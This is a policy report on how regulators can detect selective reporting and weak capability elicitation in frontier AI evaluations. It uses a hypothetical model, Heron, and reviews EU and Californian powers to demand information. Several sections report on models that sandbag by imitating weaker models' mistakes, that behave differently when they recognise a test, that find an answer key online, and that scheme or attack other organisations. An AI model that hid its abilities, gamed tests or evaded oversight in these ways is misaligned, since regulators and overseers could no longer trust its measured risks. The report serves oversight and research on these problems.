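Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers each compared the report with the criteria on their own, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

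Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so a report has only 23 to meet. Sixteen of these were each met, in part or in full, by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting 16. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 criteria for any one test, including those met only in part, and the Gemini report met at most five. The o3 report met 11 for one test and eight for another.

The developers gave different details even about the same test. All three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find problems in laboratory work. OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores for human experts but no margin of error, while Google DeepMind gave a margin of error but no expert scores. None of their reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

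The study has some weaknesses. All three researchers helped write STREAM, and only one of them made the first assessment of the Gemini report. They also chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so other developers' reports were probably worse.

The study also shows that an official can learn more by looking beyond the report. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59 per cent on the virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had asked for one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which designed the test, asked both models for all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI wrote its report, so OpenAI's choice isn't evidence of bad faith. Reed and colleagues also added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro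 beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the others.

Nobody appears to have published a STREAM assessment of a 2026 report. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but the spring 2025 reports can't show how good the current ones are.

### Comparisons with other documents

An official can also compare a system card with the developer's safety framework. Every risk in the framework should have a result in the card, and every threshold should match. The comparison works poorly if the framework is vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five large developers had become fuller but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds.

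The developer's earlier system cards show which tests it usually reports. If the card for Heron's predecessor gave results from three sets of cyber puzzles and Heron's card gives results from only one, the official can ask what happened to the other two. Comparing companies can also reveal a risk that one of them has not tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers and found that Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but had no internal or external tests for chemical ones. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess chemical threats, so an official would have good reason to ask how Anthropic had assessed them.

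A regulator can make a third comparison, between the developer's scores and those of outside testers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's evaluations of individual models, including one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. If an outside tester's score is much higher than the developer's, the developer may have left out a better run, but the tester may also have used a better harness.

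To make such comparisons easier, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines published test results from several sources and measures how completely they were reported. It covers only the published record, so it cannot show how many results a company withheld.

### Plans filed before the tests

Heron's developer could choose between reporting a score of 35 or 57.5 per cent because nobody had settled the scoring rule in advance. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to file a plan before the first run, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. Heron's plan would list the 40 puzzles, the model version, the time limit, the number of attempts and repeats, the scoring rule and the threshold.

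STREAM already asks developers whether they decided what a score would mean before or after they ran the test. In its sample answer, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent would rule out expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, because science undergraduates score 60 per cent. A higher score would lead to more testing.

Developers may object that the science is too young for fixed rules and that they need to weigh all the evidence. Reed and colleagues accept this, and suggest that companies register in advance which results would indicate substantially higher risk, but remain free to change their interpretation later. This would be enough for a regulator that keeps the original plan, since it could ask about every change.

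A plan is less useful if the developer already knows the result when filing it. Heron's team could try three sets of puzzles privately, find the one the model does worst on, and file a plan to use that set. The regulator therefore also needs to know when each run took place.

### Logs, fingerprints and computing records

A complete log has a line for every run, including those that crashed or that somebody stopped. Each line should give the model version, the test, the settings, the start time and the score. Ideally, the testing software numbers each run and creates its line before the run starts, so that nobody can wait for the score before deciding whether the run counts.

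The developer could still delete a line later. A regulator can guard against this with cryptographic fingerprints, without having to store or read the log:

1. Every evening, a program at the company calculates a short string of characters, the fingerprint, from the log file. Changing even one character of the file would produce a different fingerprint.
2. The company sends the fingerprint to the regulator, which stores it with the date. The regulator can't work out the contents of the log from it.
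3. The next day's log includes the previous fingerprint, so the company can't quietly remove a whole day.
4. If the regulator later asks for the log, it recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the ones it stored.

If the file matches the fingerprint the company sent, nobody has changed the file since then. It could still have been inaccurate or incomplete at that point, because a log that omits a run also has a valid fingerprint.

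Records of computing use can give a regulator some help in detecting unreported test runs. Developers run large tests on shared clusters of chips, where scheduling software typically records who started each job, when, and how long it ran. If the jobs used much more computing than the runs in the test log can explain, some runs may be missing from that log.

To detect selective reporting, a regulator needs records of individual computing jobs, because Heron's 400 attempts would cost too little to notice in a frontier developer's total computing bill. Even in those records, a short chemistry quiz might not stand out. A team could also keep a test out of the developer's records by running it on rented computers under another company's account.

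Finally, the regulator can ask a senior manager to sign a statement that the record is complete. For Heron it might read: "The attached log lists every run of a cyber test on any version of Heron since 1 January, including runs that failed or that we stopped. We know of no other result that bears on the cyber threshold." The second sentence covers tests by contractors and informal experiments missing from the log.

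A signature alone doesn't reveal selective reporting, but before signing, the manager has a reason to ask colleagues which evaluations they ran. In the EU, a false statement could also lead to a fine. According to Mondaq, when the AI Office requests information from a provider, it must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

### A mismatch in Heron's log

Suppose the AI Office obtains the log for Heron's cyber puzzles and finds three runs. The system card mentions only the second. Heron's framework sets the threshold for high risk at solving half the puzzles, and the scores below count first attempts only.

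| Run | Version | Puzzles solved | Note in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older checkpoint | 22 of 40 (55%) | Invalid because of a harness fault |
| 2 | Older checkpoint | 14 of 40 (35%) | Complete |
| 3 | Released version | 13 of 24 (54%) | Cancelled |

The company published the only score below the threshold, which looks bad. But the official has to rule out several innocent explanations before accusing it of selective reporting.

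The harness fault in run 1 may be real. For example, the harness may have left the hidden flags in a folder that Heron could read. The official can check the transcripts of puzzles that Heron solved in run 1 but not in run 2. If Heron opened the folder and copied the flags, the company was right to discard those results, though it should have disclosed this. If Heron broke into the target systems as intended, the fault doesn't explain the score. The official should also ask whether staff found the fault before they saw the score, and whether they checked run 2 as carefully as run 1.

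The difference could also be luck. If Heron had an independent 45 per cent chance of solving each puzzle, two identical runs would differ by eight or more puzzles about 9 per cent of the time. This would happen less often if some puzzles were easy and others hard. But luck would be a reason to combine the runs, which together give 36 out of 80, or 45 per cent. That is still below the threshold but much closer to it than the published score.

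The settings may have differed as well. If the testers gave Heron a larger computing budget in run 1, both scores are genuine, and the higher one is better evidence of what Heron can do.

Run 3 is less alarming than it looks. The puzzles were in order of difficulty, and Heron solved 13 of 24, compared with 12 of the same 24 in run 2. This suggests that the released version is about as good as the older checkpoint. The scheduling records should show whether the job crashed or somebody cancelled it, and the official can ask why nobody restarted it.

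The official then checks the computing records. A complete run takes 500 chip-hours, so the three runs should have used about 1,300. The cyber team's jobs used 2,000. The extra 700 chip-hours would be enough for another complete run, but the team may equally have used them for building the harness, for crashed jobs or for a different model. If they included a single job that loaded Heron, opened the puzzle files and ran for 500 chip-hours, that would be much stronger evidence of an unreported run.

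If the transcripts show that run 1 was valid, the company left out a result that mattered. The official still wouldn't know why, because whoever wrote the system card may never have seen run 1.

### Reports from insiders

Some omissions are visible only to people who work with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses outside assessors who work inside a company for a time and then publish their findings. It recommends that developers have no power to block those findings, and suggests that assessors state whether anything removed from a report matters to their conclusions. METR's Frontier Risk Report is a precedent for this independence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information for the report without requiring METR to get their approval before publication.

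A developer's employees may know more than any visitor. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) reports that the AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025 for employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can anonymously send documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) states that legal protection against retaliation applies from 2 August 2026. That protection comes from an EU directive, so it may do little for a tester whose employer dismisses him in San Francisco.

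The AI Office also has a complaints channel for companies that build products on another developer's model. If a company using Heron found it much better at hacking than its system card suggests, it could complain there. However, Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the channel as narrow and technical. Complainants must also give their names, so a company might hesitate to accuse its own supplier. The Office's general complaints tool is open to the public but doesn't cover model providers' obligations.

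California's law protects two groups of whistleblowers, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Any employee can tell the authorities about a suspected breach of the law, including a materially false or misleading statement about the company's safety framework. "Covered employees", who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken. The danger has to involve a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

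Some critics consider this too narrow. One told the San Francisco Public Press, in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that legislators had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people and certain threats. That criticism is fair for reports of danger, but selective reporting would usually come under the first route, which is open to all employees. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, though he may doubt that it did if its statement is as carefully worded as Heron's.

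Leaving out contractors is a more serious problem for detecting selective reporting. The Institute points out that companies often use contractors for safety tests, but legislators removed them from the bill's protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A contractor who ran the missing test on Heron could use the EU's tool but would normally have no protection under the Californian law.

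Large developers in California must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, and must update the person who made a report every month and the board every quarter. Anonymity may not help much if only a few people saw the score that was left out. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which would hardly deter a large developer, but the employee can also sue for damages.

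No publicly known case began with a report through the EU's tool or under California's new protections. The first numbers may come from California, where the Attorney General must start publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

Attorneys general have also begun to ask publicly for information. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the Attorney General's office invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. The office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. But one of the main facts in the complaint came from OpenAI, which had told the office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during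 testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. New York's Attorney General has opened a confidential portal for AI workers, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

Officials also need to understand what they receive. If an engineer sent California a log of Heron's three runs, someone would have to work out whether the harness fault was real. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* reported that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert.

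### The three evasions

The checks differ in which of the three evasions they can catch.

| Check | Test never run | Test run outside the log | True but empty summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison with other documents | Sometimes, if the framework or an earlier card includes the test | Only if an outside score looks very different | Often |
| Plan filed in advance | Yes, if the plan includes the test | No | Yes, if the plan fixes what the developer must report |
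| Log with fingerprints | Yes, if the regulator knows which test to look for | No | Yes, because the log has the details |
| Computing records | No | Sometimes, if the test was large | No |
| Signed statement | Only if it covers tests that staff considered and rejected | Only if the signatory is honest | Only if it covers all relevant results |
| Insiders | Sometimes, if they know why nobody ran it | Yes, if somebody involved speaks up | Yes, if they know what is missing |

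A nearly empty summary is the easiest evasion to deal with, because an official can see how little it contains and ask for more. A test left out of the log is much harder to find. But to hide it, the developer has to keep everyone involved quiet, and the manager who signs the statement has to lie or avoid finding out about it.

A developer that fears a test's result is safest not running the test. There is then no score to leak and no computing use to explain, and the signed statement can still be true. A regulator can prevent this only by deciding in advance which tests the developer must run.

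## How can a regulator detect weak elicitation?

A regulator that suspects weak testing can check the developer's report for signs that the testers stopped early, then run its own tests to try to get a higher score. The developer's logs won't contain that higher score, because nobody produced it.

### Signs in the report

An official with no technical staff can spot some of the signs of weak elicitation. The clearest is a single attempt per puzzle, since an attacker can usually try again. Another is a small token budget, but what counts as small depends on the task. UK AISI found that an agent needs more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. It needs thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. If Heron had 2 million tokens for puzzles that take an expert a whole day, it probably ran out on many of them. UK AISI has checked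 this pattern only for hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot.

Refusals can also hide ability. Suppose ten of Heron's 26 failures were refusals. Its score of 14 out of 40, or 35 per cent, reflects its ability only if it would have failed all ten had it attempted them. If it would have solved all ten, the score would be 60 per cent, which is above the threshold for high risk. The report therefore doesn't show which side of the threshold Heron is on.

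The official should also ask how the other failed runs ended. A run in which Heron gave up is better evidence of its ability than one that hit the token limit. UK AISI wants developers to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and notes that only some organisations do so.

If a new model fails a task its predecessor solved, that is weaker evidence of holding back than it may seem. UK AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test.

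### A score that is still rising

Suppose the developer also gives Heron 100 longer hacking tasks, with a limit of 10 million tokens each, and Heron solves 27. According to the log, ten of the solved tasks took at most 2.5 million tokens each, eight took between 2.5 million and 5 million, and nine took between 5 million and 10 million.

The success rate therefore rose from 10 to 18 to 27 per cent as the budget doubled twice. The second doubling added slightly more than the first, so the gains show no sign of shrinking. If each further doubling added eight or nine points, Heron would pass 50 per cent at 80 million tokens. The gains might shrink before then, so the official can't treat 50 per cent as Heron's score. But a third of Heron's successes came in the second half of the budget, so the official has good reason to reject any claim that 27 per cent is the most it can do.

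One set of long test runs also gives the score at every smaller budget, so a regulator needs no new runs to see how the score changes with the budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers always report scores over a range of budgets, so that readers can tell whether a score had nearly levelled off or was still rising when the budget ran out.

A developer might defend its limit as cost-effective. Irregular, the security company that worked with UK AISI, suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If every run used its full budget, Heron needed 25 million tokens per success at the lowest limit and 37 million at the highest. The lowest limit was therefore the cheapest per success, although it revealed the least ability. Cost per success helps predict what a thrifty attacker would do, but a well-funded one would keep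 going past that limit.

UK AISI is trying to find "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. These budgets may be very large for the hardest tests. In UK AISI's simulated network attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off.

Even a flat curve proves only that more tokens don't help with that harness. If a fault in the harness cut off the output of Heron's tools, Heron could fail just as often with 100 million tokens as with 10 million.

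### Repeating a few tests

Somebody has to run the model again to find such a fault. The regulator's testers could pick ten of the 26 puzzles that Heron failed and try them with the best freely available harness. Suppose Heron now solves seven. Some of this gain may come from trying again, because Heron solved nine of the 26 on later attempts with the developer's harness. The testers should also try each of the same ten puzzles once more with the developer's harness. If Heron then solves only one, luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

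A second check is to run the version without safeguards, which would show how many of the ten refused puzzles Heron can solve. The testers should still read some of the failed answers, because *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that a model trained not to refuse openly may quietly underperform instead.

The third check is to train Heron briefly on a few solved puzzles and then test it on different ones. If its score jumps from 35 to 55 per cent after it has seen three solutions, it probably had most of the hacking ability already. This reasoning gets weaker as the training gets longer, because thousands of examples could teach Heron something new.

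### Password-locked models

Researchers have tried this third check on models in which they had deliberately hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions required training on a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information.

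The method worked less well when the example solutions came from a weaker model and were often wrong. The locked models then recovered only part of their ability, however many solutions they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company trained the model on examples from an earlier version of Claude.

The researchers also tried rewarding the models for correct answers without showing them any solutions. This often worked, but a model that started out imitating a very weak one got too few mathematics problems right to learn much. A regulator could face the same difficulty with the abilities that worry it most, since nobody can write a correct example for a task that no human expert can do.

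Greenblatt and colleagues did not study developers who deliberately make an ability hard to recover. In a small side experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover the ability as models locked later.

### UK AISI's auditing games

UK AISI, working with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, made the problem harder by not telling the checkers which models were hiding abilities. In the main game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. The checkers had 160 person-hours to read answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which they could also train the models.

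| Model | What it was | Checkers' suspicion before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid ability on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The checkers classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than guessing. The percentages they gave probably exaggerate their confidence, because the checkers could win only by giving at least 90 per cent to every model that was hiding something.

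Cedar fooled the checkers because it had learned to make the same kinds of mistakes as a model that really was weaker. After the first phase, they thought it was the only one of the five models safe to release. Yew was a copy of a weak model that the checkers already knew to be honest, padded to look larger. They suspected Yew because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. A regulator that judges a model by its size could make the same false accusation.

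Training on one correct solution exposed Cedar. The checkers ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking puzzles, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Training on other kinds of task or training the models to stop refusing had not helped. A regulator therefore has to train the model on the same kind of task it wants to test.

A jump in score does not prove that a model was hiding something. Baobab, an honest model, gained ten points on difficult science questions. Oak's 35-point gain also overstates what it had hidden, since the password raised its score by only 13. The researchers concluded that removing a hidden weakness is easier than proving it existed, and they recommend that developers try such training before they test for dangerous abilities. The training can help a regulator learn how dangerous a model is, but it does not provide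 the proof needed to penalise somebody for hiding that danger.

The experiment was small. Both models that hid abilities came from the same original model, and the tasks had clear right answers. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to remove than underperformance that a model develops on its own.

Work from 2026 has added new techniques without solving this problem. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to recover hidden abilities by adjusting a few of a model's internal signals to match those of an honest version. This recovers about as much as training does, but a regulator would not normally have an honest version to copy from. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that anyone with the access such methods need could train the model instead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors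 in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) states that telling a model that underperforms on purpose from one that is simply weak normally requires reading many of its answers.

### What white-box access adds

Most outside testers can only send a model questions and read its answers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), published with AVERI, argues that this access is no longer enough to judge whether a model might escape human control, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

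When researchers removed remarks about being tested from o3's written reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. They could not have run this experiment through an ordinary account. Access to a model's internal activity can also reveal that it recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic found signs of this unspoken recognition in 6.5 per cent of cases with Claude Mythos Preview, while the model mentioned being tested in only 0.8 per cent.

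Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to at least the model's full reasoning text, its internal activity, and versions with fewer safeguards, and to be able to train the model. If a developer has a tool that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to use it too. It says they should get the same access as the company's own testers unless the company can show that outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo tests models for developers, so it would benefit from these rules.

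It also says evaluators must assume that awareness distorts every test they run without deeper access. That goes further than the evidence, since some experiments have found little effect. But the case for training access is strong, because training recovered hidden abilities in both experiments with planted weaknesses. The evidence for reading internal activity is less consistent. In the auditing game, the checkers' deception detector correctly reacted to Cedar, but it also reacted to Baobab's habit of using double negatives. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites other work in which such detectors varied from model to model and worked poorly on unfamiliar kinds of deception. They may still be worth having for the deceptive behaviour that concerns Apollo, because a tester who trains a model to behave well won't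 find out how it behaved before.

Deeper access would expose more trade secrets and add a security risk, because someone who can train a model and inspect its safety filters can work out how to bypass them. Sealed computing environments could offer more protection than the controlled interfaces Charnock and colleagues propose, but aren't yet efficient enough for large models. Apollo also favours isolated test environments and leaves the technical details to future research.

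A simpler arrangement might be enough for brief training. The regulator could choose the examples and the test puzzles, and the company's staff could run the training on their own machines and hand over the transcripts. The company would not have to share the weights. The regulator would have to trust that the staff used the right model, or send someone to watch.

### The Evaluation Differential

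A regulator without such access can still limit what a developer claims. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to narrow safety claims when a model may behave differently in tests. It defines the differential as the result under test-like conditions minus the result under conditions resembling ordinary use.

In their example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test cases, and its developer claims a rate of at most 10 per cent in ordinary use. If other evidence puts the differential at minus 20 points, the rate in ordinary use is 5 + 20 = 25 per cent, and the claim is false even though the model passed the test. More runs of the same test would not reveal this, because they would measure the same 5 per cent.

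The difference can also be positive. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was taking a web research test, found the answer key online and used it.

The proposal sorts claims into four types, which would apply to Heron roughly as follows.

| Type | Example | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | "Heron can solve 14 of these puzzles" | It stands for the conditions of the test |
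| Degraded | "Heron solves 35 per cent of such puzzles in ordinary use" | The developer weakens it, for example to a range |
| Inverted | "Heron would solve fewer than half in ordinary use", when evidence suggests it would solve 55 per cent | The developer withdraws it for ordinary use |
| Undetermined | The same claim, when nobody can estimate the differential | Readers treat it as weakened until somebody can |

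Heron's claim would probably be undetermined. To estimate the differential, an auditor has to present the same task in a setting that looks like ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that this may be impossible for tasks that exist only as tests, and a puzzle with a hidden flag is one of those.

They acknowledge other limits. Their method can't guarantee that a model is safe, and a developer that knows which cues an auditor will vary could train its model to ignore them. If the developer alone decides what counts as ordinary use, the audit may just approve what the developer already planned to say. They have also applied the method only to incidents that companies had already made public, and have run no new tests. For now, a regulator can use it mainly to identify which sentences in a system card go beyond the evidence.

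### What it proves when the checkers find nothing

Suppose the regulator's testers try everything they can and Heron solves 15 of the 40 puzzles on its first attempt, one more than in the developer's test. This shows that Heron can solve at least 15, but a better team might get it to solve 25.

When testers find no hidden ability in a model, how reassuring that is depends on their skill, which the regulator can measure by testing them on password-locked models. Suppose one in five low-scoring models is much more capable than its score suggests, and the testers detect half of these cases and never raise a false alarm. When they find nothing, the chance that a model has hidden ability falls from 20 to 11 per cent. If they could detect nine cases in ten, it would fall to about 2 per cent. The true chances may be higher, because hidden ability may be harder to find in a real model than in the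 password-locked ones.

The regulator therefore needs to leave a safety margin by acting before the measured score reaches the threshold. Apollo Research points out that the EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to include such margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

A regulator could base the margin on how much its past tests underestimated models. Suppose its testers gave these puzzles to five earlier models, and within a year somebody with a better harness or a larger budget had beaten the testers' score for each one, by one, three, four, five and seven puzzles. The regulator would take the largest gap, seven, as its margin. With the threshold at 20 puzzles, it would treat any model that solves 13 or more in the regulator's tests as high risk. Heron, which solved 15, would need the stricter safeguards.

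With only five earlier models, there is a one in six chance that Heron's gap will be the largest yet, assuming Heron is no different from the others. With 19, the chance would be one in 20. But Heron may well be different, because UK AISI found that newer models gain more from larger budgets than older ones do. The regulator might therefore add another two or three puzzles to the margin.

A regulator that uses a large margin will sometimes require strict safeguards for a harmless model. A developer that objects can offer better evidence, such as a score that has stopped rising, or let the regulator train the model. The regulator could then use a smaller margin, based on the gaps that remained after equally thorough tests of earlier models.

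## What information can the law compel a developer to hand over?

A regulator that wants to read Heron's test logs, or to train the model itself, needs either the developer's consent or a legal power. The European Commission has had such a power since August 2026. California's AI safety law requires developers to file documents they write themselves, so the state's Attorney General has had to use a general power of investigation to ask for more. The United Kingdom's testers have no such power and need the developer's consent.

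The law can get information out of a developer in two ways. A filing duty requires the developer to publish or submit certain documents without being asked, while a power to demand lets an official choose the questions. Filing duties cost little to administer and apply to every developer above the threshold, but Heron's developer could meet California's with a single sentence about its cyber puzzles, and the 57.5 per cent score would come out only if someone had the power to demand it.

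| Regime | Who may ask | For what | Before release? | Raw test logs? | The model itself? | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, through its AI Office | Documents, answers and access | Disputed while a model is still in testing | Yes, if needed to assess compliance | Yes, including the weights | A fine |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody, since developers file unasked | A safety framework, summaries and incident reports | Partly, through summaries of risk from internal use | No | No | A civil penalty for not filing |
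| Californian subpoena | The Attorney General | Material relevant to an investigation | Yes | Yes, if the subpoena covers them | Unclear | A court can order it to comply |
| US federal and UK testing | Government testers, by agreement | Access for tests | Yes | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees | No legal penalty |

### From dialogue to evaluation in the EU

According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred initial tool and may turn to its formal powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns. The AI Act also provides for a "structured dialogue" before each formal step, but the Office can skip it, so a developer can't insist on one to gain time.

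Next, the Commission can request information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask for the documentation that a provider has to draw up anyway, and for "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The second category is more useful against selective reporting because it can include records the provider never meant to send, such as Heron's 400 transcripts. The Article doesn't mention logs or transcripts, but an official could argue that a summary alone can't show whether the company tested Heron properly.

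The request must specify the information, give its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the Office asks for every cyber score and the company sends only the 35 per cent, its answer is true but incomplete, and the company could be fined. The company's lawyers may write the reply, but the company remains responsible for it. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request.

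If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to conduct its own evaluation of the model, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. Regardless of the answers, the Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Article mentions access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model, and access to source code.

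An ordinary interface would not let the Office train Heron or inspect its internal activity. But the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows the Commission to request the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must also make sure that no technical constraint seriously impedes the evaluation.

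The regulation doesn't mention further training or versions without safeguards, but if Heron's own testers can use them, the AI Office has a good argument that it should too. The Commission can also set minimum speeds and capacity. Without these, a company could obey the order and still provide a connection too slow for runs of 50 million tokens.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging of what the Commission's evaluators do. With logging on, Heron's developer might read the Office's private puzzles and train its next model on them.

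The Office can appoint outside experts to do the work, which may help with its shortage of staff. It has to consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the past 12 months, but the regulation doesn't automatically exclude those who have. This safeguard is sensible, though it could shrink an already small pool of testers. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel without a separate selection procedure. The provider can raise concerns about an expert's independence but can't veto the appointment.

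### What the Commission can do with the results

Article 93 lets the Commission act on its findings by asking a provider to bring its documentation into line with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Even if Heron's log showed that the company had hidden a high score, the AI Office would still have to evaluate Heron before it could demand stronger safeguards. Article 93 does not set this condition for a recall, which needs only to be "necessary and appropriate", but the Commission would probably want evidence from its own tests before taking such a drastic step.

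If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission sees an apparent breach of the Act, the implementing regulation allows it to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These include keeping a model off the market.

A developer that ignores a request or denies access breaches the Act, and faces the same maximum fine under *Article 101* as one that breaks the Act's other rules on general-purpose models. Christoph gives a lower maximum for ignoring a request or denying access, but the Article makes no such distinction.

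### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office probably sent its first requests for information on Monday 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler represents AI providers and knows the title of the requests, and his date fits two reports from 26 August. Borak (2026) reported the requests in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, and Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mondaq gives 29 August, which those reports show is too late. Its date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*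 (2026) quotes.

The requests went to two groups of companies. The first included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission asked them how they protect a model from theft, by people or by an AI, and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also asked what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model once the public can use it.

Companies in the second group had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. They had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. A spokesman confirmed that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Reports put the number at more than 30 companies but differ on whether that covers both groups or only the second.

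The safety questions, as Virkkunen described them, dealt more with a company's procedures than with its test results. Heron's developer could answer all of them accurately without disclosing the 57.5 per cent score. But it would have to describe how outsiders test its models, and the AI Office could then ask those outsiders what they found.

Cooperation may have spared some companies a formal request. Virkkunen said that some providers had not received one because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice, while others can expect more requests, according to Christoph. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code but still received formal requests after their agents attacked other organisations.

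The AI Office called each letter a "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether companies had to answer. According to Mondaq, separate rules for some AI systems built on these models let a company ignore a simple request, although it risks a fine if it replies with false information. Article 91, which covers the models themselves, has no such exception and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering. That appears to be a matter of practice, since neither Article 91 nor Article 101 requires it.

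### What became of the replies

In early November, about 11 weeks after the first requests, the AI Office was still analysing the companies' answers, Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved.

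The Commission still lacked these basic facts nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports, but the reports had not given the Commission an overall view. It had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

A power to demand information can't uncover an intrusion that nobody at OpenAI has noticed, because the company can answer every question honestly without mentioning it. The Commission could still ask how the company searches for such intrusions, how far back its logs go and how many of them anyone has read. The answers would show how seriously to take a statement that there were no other intrusions.

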